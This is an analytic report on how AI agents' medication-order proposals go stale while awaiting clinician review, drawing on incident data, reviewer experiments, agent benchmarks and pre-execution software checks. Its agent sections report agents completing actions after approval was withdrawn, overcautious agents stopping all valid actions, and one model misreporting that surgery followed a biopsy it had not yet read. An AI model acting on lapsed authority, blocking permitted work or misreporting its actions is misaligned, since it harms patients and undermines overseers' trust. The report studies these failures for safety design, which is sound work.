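The warnings often failed in these cases. Once a nurse had given a one-time dose, the system moved the order off the active list, so a second order didn't trigger a warning. The system also didn't warn about an order for oral potassium if the first order was for intravenous potassium. Many of the warnings that did appear were false alarms about two drugs of the same class that the patient was meant to have. Wetterneck says doctors tend to ignore warnings when more than 15% are false.

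An AI agent would be like another person entering orders on the ward round, except that colleagues might not see its order until someone approved it. The missing warnings are also a lesson for anyone writing a condition check. A check for potassium would need to cover recent doses as well as active orders, and potassium by any route. If the condition were only "no active order for potassium", it would hold again as soon as a nurse had given the first dose, because that order would no longer be active.

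Hospitals still have good reason to prefer computerised ordering to paper. In the unit that had about 16 prescriptions per patient per day, 3.4% of prescriptions contained an error, compared with 27% in a similar unit on paper. Computers are good at preventing illegible or incomplete orders, but much less good at showing one doctor what another has just done. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* also found mixed results on an orthopaedic ward. After computerised ordering began, errors in giving drugs fell from 17.1% to 14.1% of the medications observed, but drugs given at the wrong time rose from 0.7% to 2.0%. Enoxaparin accounted for most of the mistimed doses.

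Incident reports suggest that the problem persisted. *Duplicate Medication Order Errors* (Bocknek, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in Pennsylvania's patient safety journal, reviewed 377 reports from 95 healthcare facilities and judged 304 to be duplicate-order errors. Of these, 131 (43%) involved the same order placed twice, 98 involved two drugs of the same class, and 70 involved the same drug in a different form of order.

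Software problems contributed to 63 of the 304 errors, an earlier dose or order that nobody had stopped to 52, and poor coordination between clinicians to 44. Staff found 72 of the duplicates while checking a patient's medicine list during the hospital stay, but only 36 when a pharmacist verified the order. To catch a stale proposal, a reviewer would need to do something closer to a full check of the medicine list, which takes much longer than reading a single order.

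### A potassium overdose

*Comprehensive Analysis of a Medication Dosing Error Related to CPOE* (Horský, Kuperman and Patel, 2005) examines a single serious case in detail. An elderly patient with kidney failure and other illnesses needed treatment for low potassium. Over about two days, the patient received more than three times the maximum intravenous dose of potassium, according to Healthcare IT News' *IT no cure-all for prescription errors*. Excess potassium can stop the heart, and failing kidneys are slow to remove it.

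Horský and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of events from the ordering system's logs, interviewed the clinicians, and inspected the screens they had used. A log records what a doctor ordered and when, but not what she believed the patient's potassium to be. An interview can reveal that belief, and the screen may explain why she held it. The researchers concluded that several faults had combined: a confusing display of laboratory results, an ordering system that was hard to use, gaps in training and weak safeguards.

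The display of results is the fault most relevant to stale proposals, because giving potassium changes the level that prompted the order. Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.0 at 08:00, below the normal range, and a doctor orders an infusion that finishes at 14:00. At 16:00 a colleague checks the results, and the latest value is still 3.0. If she orders another infusion, she may be treating a deficiency that the first one has already corrected.

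A version check on the laboratory results would pass here because nobody has posted a new result, and so would a condition check for "latest potassium below 3.5". The order also needs a condition that the patient has had no potassium since the blood was drawn. The same applies to insulin and blood glucose, or any drug whose dose depends on a result that the drug changes.

That example is invented. An outdated result was part of the explanation for the real overdose, but Horský and colleagues also blamed the ordering screens, the training and the safeguards. They recommended new alerts and changes to the layout, the training and the steps for ordering potassium. Horský later said that the hospital, New York Presbyterian, had adopted all the recommendations.

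### Orders signed now and released later

Some ordinary orders wait after a clinician has signed them. In Houston Methodist's *Outpatient Electrolyte Replacement* (2026), a set of orders for infusion patients, items such as the drip-line flush start "when released". The potassium protocol applies only if the patient's potassium is below 3.5, creatinine (a waste product used to judge kidney function) is below 1.5, and the blood results are recent. The dose depends on the potassium level, so a patient below 3.0 gets 40 milliequivalents.

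The doctor here approves a rule instead of a dose, and staff check the rule's conditions by hand on the day they apply it. Munson Healthcare's form works similarly for magnesium, with 2 grams for a mildly low result and 4 grams for a lower one. If the result is below 1.2, the dose is still 4 grams, but the pharmacy must notify the doctor. The form also requires an expiry date for the order.

An order like this is less likely to go stale than a fixed dose, because nobody sets the dose until the result is in. Like any condition check, it can still miss a fact that nobody listed, such as a potassium-raising drug started the day before.

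Case reports give some idea of how a treatment can continue after the facts behind it have changed. *Failure to respond to or monitor hypokalemia* (low potassium), published by the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, describes a 39-year-old woman whose oncologist had planned her chemotherapy in February. At her first session on 20 March, her potassium was 2.9, which the laboratory flagged as critical, and the oncologist prescribed potassium capsules. When she returned for her second session five days later, only a new blood test could show whether the capsules had corrected her potassium level. Any treatment that a doctor plans weeks ahead and gives in stages carries the same risk of relying on outdated facts.

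AHRQ PSNet's *forgotten med*, from a US government collection of safety cases, describes an order that stayed active after the facts behind it had changed. A patient's medication orders moved with her from a hospital to a nursing facility. Her blood glucose had been between 150 and 250 in hospital. Three days after the move, a doctor saw that it was between 90 and 140, close to normal. He cancelled her four-times-daily glucose checks and the insulin doses that depended on them, but didn't notice a separate order for glargine, a long-acting insulin. Four days later she became unresponsive, with a glucose of 22. She improved quickly after intravenous sugar.

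Like a careful reviewer, the doctor had gone back to the record, found new results and changed orders to match. But he changed only the orders he noticed, and he cancelled the glucose checks, which were the most likely way to discover that the remaining insulin was too much. The glargine was not a queued order, and it was appropriate when the hospital ordered it, so a check at approval would not have helped.

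### What incident reports leave out

Calculating the rate of stale orders requires the number that went stale and the total number that clinicians placed. Incident reports don't include the total, and they badly undercount the stale orders. Bocknek and colleagues identified 304 duplicates, about three per facility. Nurses in Wetterneck's study, who searched for errors, found 167 duplicates in two units of one hospital within months. The Pennsylvania reports may be only a selection, but even so, most duplicates probably never lead to a report.

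We also can't use incident reports to estimate how likely a later check is to catch an error. Pharmacists found 12% of the reported duplicates during verification, but their true success rate would be much higher if they had stopped hundreds of others without filing a report, or lower if hundreds had slipped past everyone. Wetterneck said that staff caught most of the duplicates in her study, which is better evidence because her nurses searched for errors themselves.

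Many incident reports omit the cause of the error. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* identified a cause in only 403 (31%) of about 1,300 reports of errors related to computerised ordering. Duplicate orders and wrong doses were among the most common problems. A stale order could produce either, and a reporter who saw only the wrong dose would have no reason to mention that it had been correct earlier.

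Reports of potassium errors have the same problem. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* covers 440 potassium incidents, and the most common types were the wrong concentration (149) and the wrong medicine (105). These categories don't show whether the order was ever correct. Finding out would mean going back through the logs, as Horský and colleagues did, but that is a lot of work even for one case and would be impractical for all 440.

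Incident reports are most likely to omit errors that looked normal to everyone. If the doctor approves a stale order, the pharmacist verifies it and the patient comes to no obvious harm, nobody sees anything to report. Even if the man with the clot had bled after his enoxaparin, his doctors might well have considered the bleeding a known side effect of the drug.

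## Experiments with clinicians: what reviewers catch

Incident reports include only the errors that someone noticed. In an experiment, researchers can also measure how many errors clinicians miss, because they plant the errors themselves. In most of the experiments below, clinicians reviewed diagnoses, summaries or drug doses that came from an AI system, or that researchers presented as AI output. None of the experiments used a queue of AI-proposed medication orders, so the results apply to stale proposals only by analogy.

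Where an error appears strongly affects whether a reviewer catches it. If the agent had proposed 800 mg of enoxaparin for a man weighing 80 kg, the doctor could have spotted the mistake in the draft. But the problem with the order she approved was visible only in the record. The same is true of nearly all stale proposals, so a reviewer who is good at finding mistakes in drafts may still miss them.

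### Reviewing an AI's consultations afterwards

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested something fairly close to a review queue in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text but had instructions not to give individual diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote a clinical note and drafted a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later read both, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

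In this randomised simulation, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE as the interviewer, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to leave all advice to the reviewer. Twenty physicians with more experience served as reviewers without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others graded the results.

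| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (graded by AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Graders rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |

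Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times come from an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

The reviewers accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but their edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 cases and made it worse in 13. The graders thought the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 26 cases. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some of the worsening may be regression towards the mean, since a very good draft has more room to get worse. But the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they had the interview transcript on the same screen.

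No case could change while it waited for review, because the interview was over, the reviewer worked from a fixed transcript, and each scenario had a set answer. In interviews after the study, reviewers also said they had too few ways to contact the patient directly. A physician who suspected that a patient had got worse since the interview could only ask for a follow-up consultation. The study is decent evidence that physicians can review AI work later if the facts stay the same, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a change.

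g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by now, and a current one would probably write better drafts. That would leave reviewers with fewer reasoning errors to catch, but a patient's kidneys can fail during the wait however good the model is.

### Deliberately wrong advice

The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), which put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses.

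Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from going ahead automatically. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion, the figure was 92%. The nurse then tried to persuade each doctor to accept the unsafe dose in one of the cases, but only two doctors, both junior, switched to accepting it.

They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would be a serious problem in a queue. In the earlier made-up example, a six-hour wait made about 2 proposals in 100 wrong. A reviewer who stopped proposals at these rates would block about 30 of the 100, and fewer than two of those would be wrong. She would probably soon start letting more through, including some wrong ones.

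Doctors do much worse when the wrong advice is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They read mammograms alongside a suggested score for how suspicious each one looked, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Although the evidence against the wrong suggestions was in the images, they cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

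An outdated dose is usually plausible too, as the enoxaparin order was, so the 83% from intensive care is probably too optimistic for stale proposals.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. Their top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group whose suggestions had no planted errors.

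That average includes three cases without errors, so it understates how much the wrong suggestions reduced the physicians' accuracy. If the physicians did as well as the other group on those three cases, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

Some evidence also comes from real use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

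It found 60% fewer errors in the drafts that clinicians used, at 0.27 per draft instead of 0.69. But subtle clinical reasoning errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Clinicians seem to reject obviously bad drafts and accept the ones that read well.

### When the error is only in the record

An older experiment without AI is more relevant to stale proposals. In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014) gave 116 trainee doctors a written handover and ten minutes with a simulated intensive care patient's EHR. Each of the two cases contained 14 safety issues, and the trainees found about 39% of them on their first attempt.

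One of the issues was an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidney function, almost the same error as in the enoxaparin example. Only 21% of first-time participants noticed it, while 53% noticed an important change in blood pressure or other vital signs over more than a day.

A clinician reviewing one order might do better than a trainee looking for 14 problems, because she has less to find. But the trainees knew that their job was to search the record, and a clinician given a finished proposal has less reason to open the record.

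Eye-tracking data from the intensive care study suggest that a clinician often wouldn't check the chart or the patient again before responding to a proposal. Doctors looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but no more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. The eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors. The doctors had assessed the patient minutes earlier, so they could presumably reject a bad dose from memory. A doctor working through a queue may have no such memory to compare the proposal with.

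The estimate of harm depends heavily on which study supplies the miss rate. The earlier calculation for six-hour waits assumed that reviewers miss 70% of wrong orders, and gave about 29 injured patients a year. That figure would be 7 if reviewers missed 17%, as they did with the unsafe intensive care doses, and 33 if they missed 79%, as they did with the antibiotic doses. The higher figure seems closer to the truth for stale proposals, because the reviewer has to find the problem in the record, as with the antibiotic doses.

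### What reviewers know that software doesn't

There is still a good case for having a clinician review proposed orders. Anyone at the bedside knows about a spoken order before software can find it in the record. A doctor may also know that a patient is about to go to surgery, or that the family has just mentioned an allergy.

Clinicians also seem better than AI reviewers at noticing missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to find faults in clinical notes. The models were fairly good at detecting added or altered facts but close to chance at detecting removed ones. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. A stale proposal resembles a note with an omission because it lacks the new result.

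These advantages depend on who does the reviewing. A clinician who has spent the morning with the patient may know about the heparin before she opens the proposal, while a colleague covering the queue for three wards knows only what she sees on the screen and looks up. Sending proposals to the clinician looking after the patient would make better use of her knowledge, though they might wait longer for her to be free.

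### Changing the review screen

The obvious remedy is to show the reviewer what has changed since the agent read the record. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with AI summaries of medical records and consultations. Its software highlights important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out. Three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half with the highlights, and marked important content missing from the summary.

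| | Without highlights | With highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions the clinicians marked themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions marked by a clinician or highlighted by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Even with the source available, clinicians working alone found only half the omissions. They may have missed some because they judged importance differently from the answer key, which GPT-5 produced. With the software's highlights, they found 60.3%, though the rise could be chance (p = 0.08). There is no sign that the highlights made them search less carefully, since clinicians found 22.3% of the omissions in places the software hadn't highlighted.

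The 79% needs some caution because an omission counted as covered if the software highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored the highlight. Clinicians marked only about half of the highlighted sentences themselves. Doctors who already dismiss duplicate-order warnings might dismiss these highlights too.

The software also had to highlight 62% of the source sentences to find about 90% of the omissions in summaries of hospital stays. A list of changes since 07:00 could also show too much. Stephenson and colleagues report more than 1,400 items of data a day for one intensive care patient, or about 350 in a six-hour wait. Showing only changes to the basis would make the list much shorter but, like a version check on the basis, could miss the epidural.

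Another option is to show clinicians the evidence before the recommendation. Every doctor in the intensive care study worked this way, choosing a dose before seeing the AI's. That may be one reason they stopped so many unsafe doses, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's dose first, so we can't tell how much the sequence mattered. In 46% of cases, doctors still changed their prescription after seeing the recommendation. A clinician who works out every dose herself also saves little time by having an agent.

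Adding explanations looks less promising. The doctors in intensive care looked at the AI's explanations no more often when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A screen that shows the current values beside the old ones might therefore help by making the proposed order easier to check.

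Asking more specific questions may help too. Fox and colleagues got better results from AI models by having them list the facts in a consultation and check each one against the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. Even then, their two best methods detected only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. A doctor's equivalent would be a prompt such as "Is clearance still at least 30?", but the study tested software, so the benefit for people is a guess.

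The evidence is better for practice with the record itself. Stephenson and colleagues showed trainees what they had missed and where in the EHR to find it. When 25 of them tried a different case at least a week later, their average score rose from 40% to 63%. Recognition of the wrong antibiotic doses rose from 21% to 48%, so about half still went undetected.

### Less time and fewer errors

Reviewers in these experiments had more time than a busy queue would allow. The intensive care doctors had about 7 minutes per patient, the trainees had 10, and the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. At 11 minutes each, a clinician would review about 5.5 proposals an hour, compared with the 12 assumed in the queue calculations. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation couldn't reproduce the time pressure and competing demands of a real unit. Rushed reviewers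 would probably catch fewer errors, but these experiments didn't compare rushed and unhurried reviewers.

Wrong advice was also much more common in these experiments than it should be in a hospital, making up a third of the intensive care recommendations and half of the suggestions given to one group in Pakistan. A clinician who finds an error in one proposal in 50 has less reason to stay alert, particularly after a week without errors.

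Other features of simulations could make clinicians look worse than they are. In practice, doctors can examine the patient again, phone a colleague or ask the pharmacist, and they often already know the patient. The g-AMIE reviewers had no specific training for their task and used an unfamiliar screen.

A more direct experiment would be fairly easy to build from Stephenson and colleagues' simulated EHR. Clinicians would review a queue of proposals, most of them still correct, while new results and orders arrived in the record. One group would see only the proposals, and the other would also see what had changed. Researchers could then measure how many invalidated proposals each group approved, how many correct ones it blocked, and how long its reviews took.

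## Experiments with AI agents: whether they notice that the facts have changed

Reviewers often miss a change that appears only in the record, so it would help if the agent that drafted an order withdrew or corrected it when the facts changed. The best evidence on whether agents do this comes from office and software tasks. Two well-known tests of medical agents' orders can't measure this, because nobody else changes the record while the agent works.

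### When an approval lapses partway through a task

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested agents running on five AI models with 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to data on a computer service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. After the agent's first step to prepare or make the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those facts.

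Each model had 36 runs in each of three conditions, from 18 tasks with two different changes. In the first condition, the agent received no signal of the change. In the second, a factual notice came with the result of the preparation step. In the third, the agent got no notice but could check a status tool at any time. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

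| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the tool after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

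Fable's denominators are smaller because its provider refused many requests under a cybersecurity filter. The refusals clustered in certain tasks, so its rates aren't strictly comparable with the others.

A notice nearly eliminated the problem for GPT and the two Claude models, although with only 36 runs, GPT's true failure rate could be as high as 14%. In the runs with notices, 12 of Qwen's 15 failures occurred because it sent the final change together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive.

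The status tool helped only GPT, the one model that used it, and GPT may not check in other kinds of work. In two coding tasks, the instructions named a command for checking whether the approval was still valid. The approval lapsed without warning in 12 runs by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, and the models never used the command before first trying to publish their code.

The "no signal" figures make the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. Those 14 runs are closer to the enoxaparin case, where the new clearance was in the record.

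### Reminders and current values

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test closer to healthcare. Claude Opus 5 had to book a suitable clinic appointment using emails, a calendar and a booking site. After the agent had seen where a session would take place, the location changed without an announcement. The agent booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation screen showed nothing extra, in 2 when it was given a reminder to recheck and a link to the right page, and in 15 when the screen showed the current location.

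In another task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim for whichever was smaller, the claim minus the deductible or the policy's limit. The limit changed after the agent had read it. This time Opus 5 reread the policy without prompting and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, or 9 of 10 when the approval screen showed the current policy. (Sonnet's gain was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests they had run.)

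The same model never detected the change in one task and always detected it in another, so a hospital can't assume that an agent that rechecks kidney function will also recheck the medicine list. Asking the agent to recheck seems to be a weak safeguard. Giving it the new value, as in "clearance is now 26", should work much better.

An agent that is given the time may still not recheck facts when it should. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) used more than 1,800 conversations to test whether agents look something up again after a delay. Even with time stamps, their decisions about whether to do so matched people's preferences poorly. *STALE* (2026) tested whether models recognise and act on changes to facts in their memory. The best model scored 55.2%, and models often retrieved the updated evidence without acting on it.

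### Agents that have already finished

The agents in the 18-task study were still working when the facts changed. The agent that proposed enoxaparin at 07:00, however, had probably finished within minutes, so no model was running at 10:30 to react to the new clearance. A finished agent can't detect a change unless software starts it again.

Santos-Grueiro tested something close to a review queue with LangChain, software for building agents. LangChain can pause an agent's request until a person approves it, then carry it out without rechecking the facts. In 23 runs, a relevant fact changed before the request went through. LangChain carried out all 28 outdated requests without giving the model a turn to respond.

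Restarted agents can still be useful, though. When the receiving service checked requests at the last moment and refused the outdated ones, the four models other than Qwen reread the data in all 20 of their runs. They then made 19 changes, all with valid approval. Agents recovered less reliably in the 18-task study. With such a service, there was still a permitted way to finish in 42 of each model's runs. GPT found it in 30 of those runs and Sonnet in 16.

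A hospital's software has to detect a relevant change to restart an agent at the right moment. Software that can do this could also block the order or warn the clinician directly. The agent would contribute by judging whether the change matters and drafting a replacement order, such as enoxaparin once a day instead of twice.

Agents can also be too quick to stop valid actions. In a separate study of 54 tasks by Santos-Grueiro, the software showed each model whether the facts behind an action were still valid, and the model then had to proceed or stop without rechecking. GPT proceeded with only 4 of 215 actions flagged as invalid, but it also stopped all 54 valid actions. Sonnet stopped every flagged action and 32 of the 54 valid ones. GPT's stated reason was that it needed to recheck first, so it might do better in a hospital where it could. The option to proceed was also called "safe_commit",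 which may have made the models more cautious.

Even a small rate of mistaken withdrawals adds up if the agent restarts often. Suppose a patient's record changes once an hour and each change restarts the agent, which wrongly withdraws 5% of sound proposals each time. After six hours, it would have withdrawn 26% of them. If only changes to the basis restarted the agent, and these occurred 0.02 times an hour, it would wrongly withdraw about 0.6% over the same period. But then scheduling the epidural would not restart the agent.

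Approving one proposal can also make another stale. In one LangChain test, all five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once. The approval for both changes applied to version 7 of the ticket, but the first change created version 8. LangChain still made the second change in all five runs. A medication agent might similarly propose a potassium infusion and a drug that raises potassium. Once a clinician approves either one, the other proposal is based on an outdated medicine list, which matters unless the agent planned the two together.

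### Why benchmark scores don't settle the question

A benchmark can give full credit to an agent that acts after its permission has been withdrawn. τ-bench, a standard test, has agents handle customers' requests, such as returning an item or cancelling an order. Santos-Grueiro added an account permission to three of its tasks and withdrew it just before the agent first changed the database. GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma went ahead in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit. The scorer checks only whether the database matches the expected result. That was reasonable for the original tasks, which had no such permission, but it means a high score is not evidence that an agent respects a withdrawal.

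*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), one of the main medical benchmarks, has 300 tasks built around the records of about 100 patients. An agent has up to eight rounds, and in each it can look something up, submit an order or finish. Some tasks call for magnesium or potassium only if the patient's level is low.

MedAgentBench's software checks that an order is in a readable format, reports success to the agent, and discards the order. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, also notes that the server acknowledges orders without saving them. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for requests such as tests and referrals: agents submitted 189, and none were in the record afterwards. An agent that ordered potassium and then reread the medicine list therefore wouldn't even find its own order. Jiang and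 colleagues designed the benchmark this way partly because the server takes about 90 seconds to start, and they would have had to reset it between tasks if it saved orders.

The scoring can also fail to detect that an agent never checked the facts. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs and removed the laboratory lookup that should have come before the order. MedAgentBench's grader still passed all 38. A simple rule-based checker flagged all of them, so this flaw would be easy to fix. Only three of the benchmark's original 300 tasks require a medication order.

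According to *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, an agent that finishes without acting can pass up to 41.7% of the tasks in MedAgentBench and its successor. A test of stale proposals would need to avoid rewarding inaction in this way, or an agent that withdrew every order would look safe. GPT-4.1 scored 91% on the successor, but this doesn't show that the model would notice a new result, because the successor changed the agent's tools and instructions but kept the same record system.

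*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the problem of discarded orders by saving what the agent orders on the server. Test scripts then look for the right drug, dose and frequency in the record. The 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and take an average of 27 tool calls. But each task runs on a fresh, isolated copy of the record that only the agent can change, so no new laboratory results or orders from colleagues, such as heparin, appear during the task.

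The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, and newer models would probably do better. One common failure was describing the right action in a note without creating the order. A restarted agent could fail in the same way when it should withdraw a proposal, writing in a note that the enoxaparin was no longer appropriate but leaving the proposal in the queue.

PhysicianBench could be adapted fairly easily to test whether an agent notices that the facts have changed. A script could post a new kidney result after the agent had read the old one, or after it had drafted the order, and then restart the agent.

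If a restarted agent proposes a different order, that is weak evidence that the patient's facts have changed, because orders can vary even when the inputs are identical. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models on 50 tasks, five times each with identical inputs. At a setting that makes output more random, Llama 3.1 8B changed a clinical code, dose or similar detail in 28 of the 43 tasks in which it ordered anything. Neither model did so at a nearly deterministic setting. GPT-5.5, a larger model, was also inconsistent, and succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of the PhysicianBench tasks.

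### Seeing new evidence without acting on it

In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on records that grow over time. Their benchmark, WARD, follows 40 real hospital cases through 240 decision points, such as the arrival of a scan or biopsy result. At each point, the model receives everything available by then, picks out the relevant evidence, describes the patient's condition and proposes what to do next. Twenty physicians reviewed the reference answers.

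The 12 models that produced usable answers were much better at finding evidence than at using it. On a scale that penalises both missing and unnecessary items, the median score was 48% for evidence, 18% for the patient's condition and 12% for next actions. Even when models had found relevant evidence, they missed between 74% (the best model) and 91% (the worst) of the conclusions and critical actions linked to it. When the patient's condition changed, models included the new facts about it immediately at most 16% of the time.

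These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models did, because the scoring is strict. Three physicians who answered 50 of the decision points scored only 19 percentage points higher than the models on next actions. If the models did about as well on those 50 as on the full set, the physicians scored roughly 31%.

Models also did better on the simpler question of whether to keep investigating, continue treatment, wait for a result, or move to discharge or follow-up. When the right answer changed, the median model gave the new one about 58% of the time. The rate was that high partly because there were only four options and late correct answers counted. Even so, a restarted agent might do better if asked "Should this order still go ahead?" than if given an open request to review the patient.

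In WARD, the model answers each decision point without seeing its earlier answers, so it doesn't test whether an agent would abandon its own proposal. The setup is more like restarting an agent with the current record and no memory of its draft. After correctly identifying a piece of evidence at one decision point, a model missed it at the next 38% of the time (the median across models). A restarted agent could therefore find the clearance of 26 but overlook the heparin. Most of the cases involve cancer, so the rates may be different for routine drug dosing.

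Ding and colleagues also let four models manage ten of the cases through simulated tools. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra went ahead with breast surgery before the biopsy report was available, read the report only afterwards, and then stated that the surgery had followed confirmation of cancer. A medication agent that made the same mistake could justify a dose by citing a laboratory result it hadn't read when it chose that dose. Any "record read at" time on a proposal should therefore come from the software's log, not from the agent's account.

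## Experiments with software checks made just before an action takes effect

Reviewers often miss a change that appears only in the record, and agents often don't look for one. A software check run just before the action takes effect doesn't depend on either of them noticing the change. In 2026 several research groups tested such checks on databases, insurance claims, simulated machines and simulated medical devices. None used medication orders, so the hospital versions below are analogies. The researchers also chose which changes happened and which were dangerous, so their percentages show what each check can and can't catch, but not how often a hospital would need it.

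### Three checks on a live database

Zheng and colleagues built a set of tests called ShiftGuard to compare the two version checks and the condition check. It covers 16 computing tasks, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or giving a colleague access to a system. In the main test, a script proposed the right action for each task, and a second program changed the data before the action took effect. The researchers tested each check on 1,600 changes that made the action unsafe and 1,600 harmless ones. For instance, if the task was to release a data set that had passed validation, a failed validation was an unsafe change and an audit update was harmless.

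| Check | Unsafe actions let through | Harmless changes blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Recheck, then act as a separate step | 100% | 0% |
| Version check, any change | 0% | 100% |
| Version check, only the record the agent read | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% |

The 80% comes from the mix of changes the researchers chose. The narrower version check blocked all 1,280 harmless changes that altered the record the agent had read, and none of the 320 that altered only monitoring data stored elsewhere.

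The number of needless blocks depends on how many changes are harmless. In another test, 16 programs changed the data at random times while agents prepared their actions. The narrower version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of all actions when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were harmless.

When changes came at random times, the separate recheck let through unsafe actions in at most 0.2% of attempts. The table shows a higher rate because, in the main test, the second program always made its change between the recheck and the action, a gap that normally lasts less than a millisecond.

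For a medication order, the time between the recheck and execution matters most. At the illustrative rate of 0.02 changes per hour, a recheck two minutes before execution would miss a later change in about one in 1,500 proposals, compared with one in nine for a six-hour wait with no recheck. A hospital would therefore gain far more from adding any late recheck than from merging the recheck and the order into a single step. Merging them is still better, and it takes almost no computer time, since the condition check in ShiftGuard typically took 0.19 milliseconds.

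### Hazards that nobody listed

The condition check scored perfectly in the main test partly because Zheng and colleagues used only unsafe changes that affected facts their conditions covered. They therefore added five hazards that the conditions left out and ran each one 20 times. The check let the action through every time. All five hazards have rough equivalents in a hospital.

| Hazard in the database | Medication equivalent | Both version checks |
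| --- | --- | --- |
| A newer data set is already in use | A colleague has already ordered a newer regimen | Block |
| The approval for an access request has expired | The approving doctor no longer has authority over the patient | Block |
| Someone is already replacing the same password | A nurse is already giving the drug | Block |
| Another job has started using the file to be deleted | Anaesthetists have scheduled an epidural | Allow |
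| Other jobs have used up the shared capacity | Other orders have used up the maximum daily dose | Allow |

The version checks, even the "any change" check, missed the last two because their counters didn't cover the tables that held the data. A version check on a patient's whole record has the same limit. It would stop the enoxaparin order before the epidural if the procedure schedule were part of that record, but not if the operating theatres kept their schedule in separate software.

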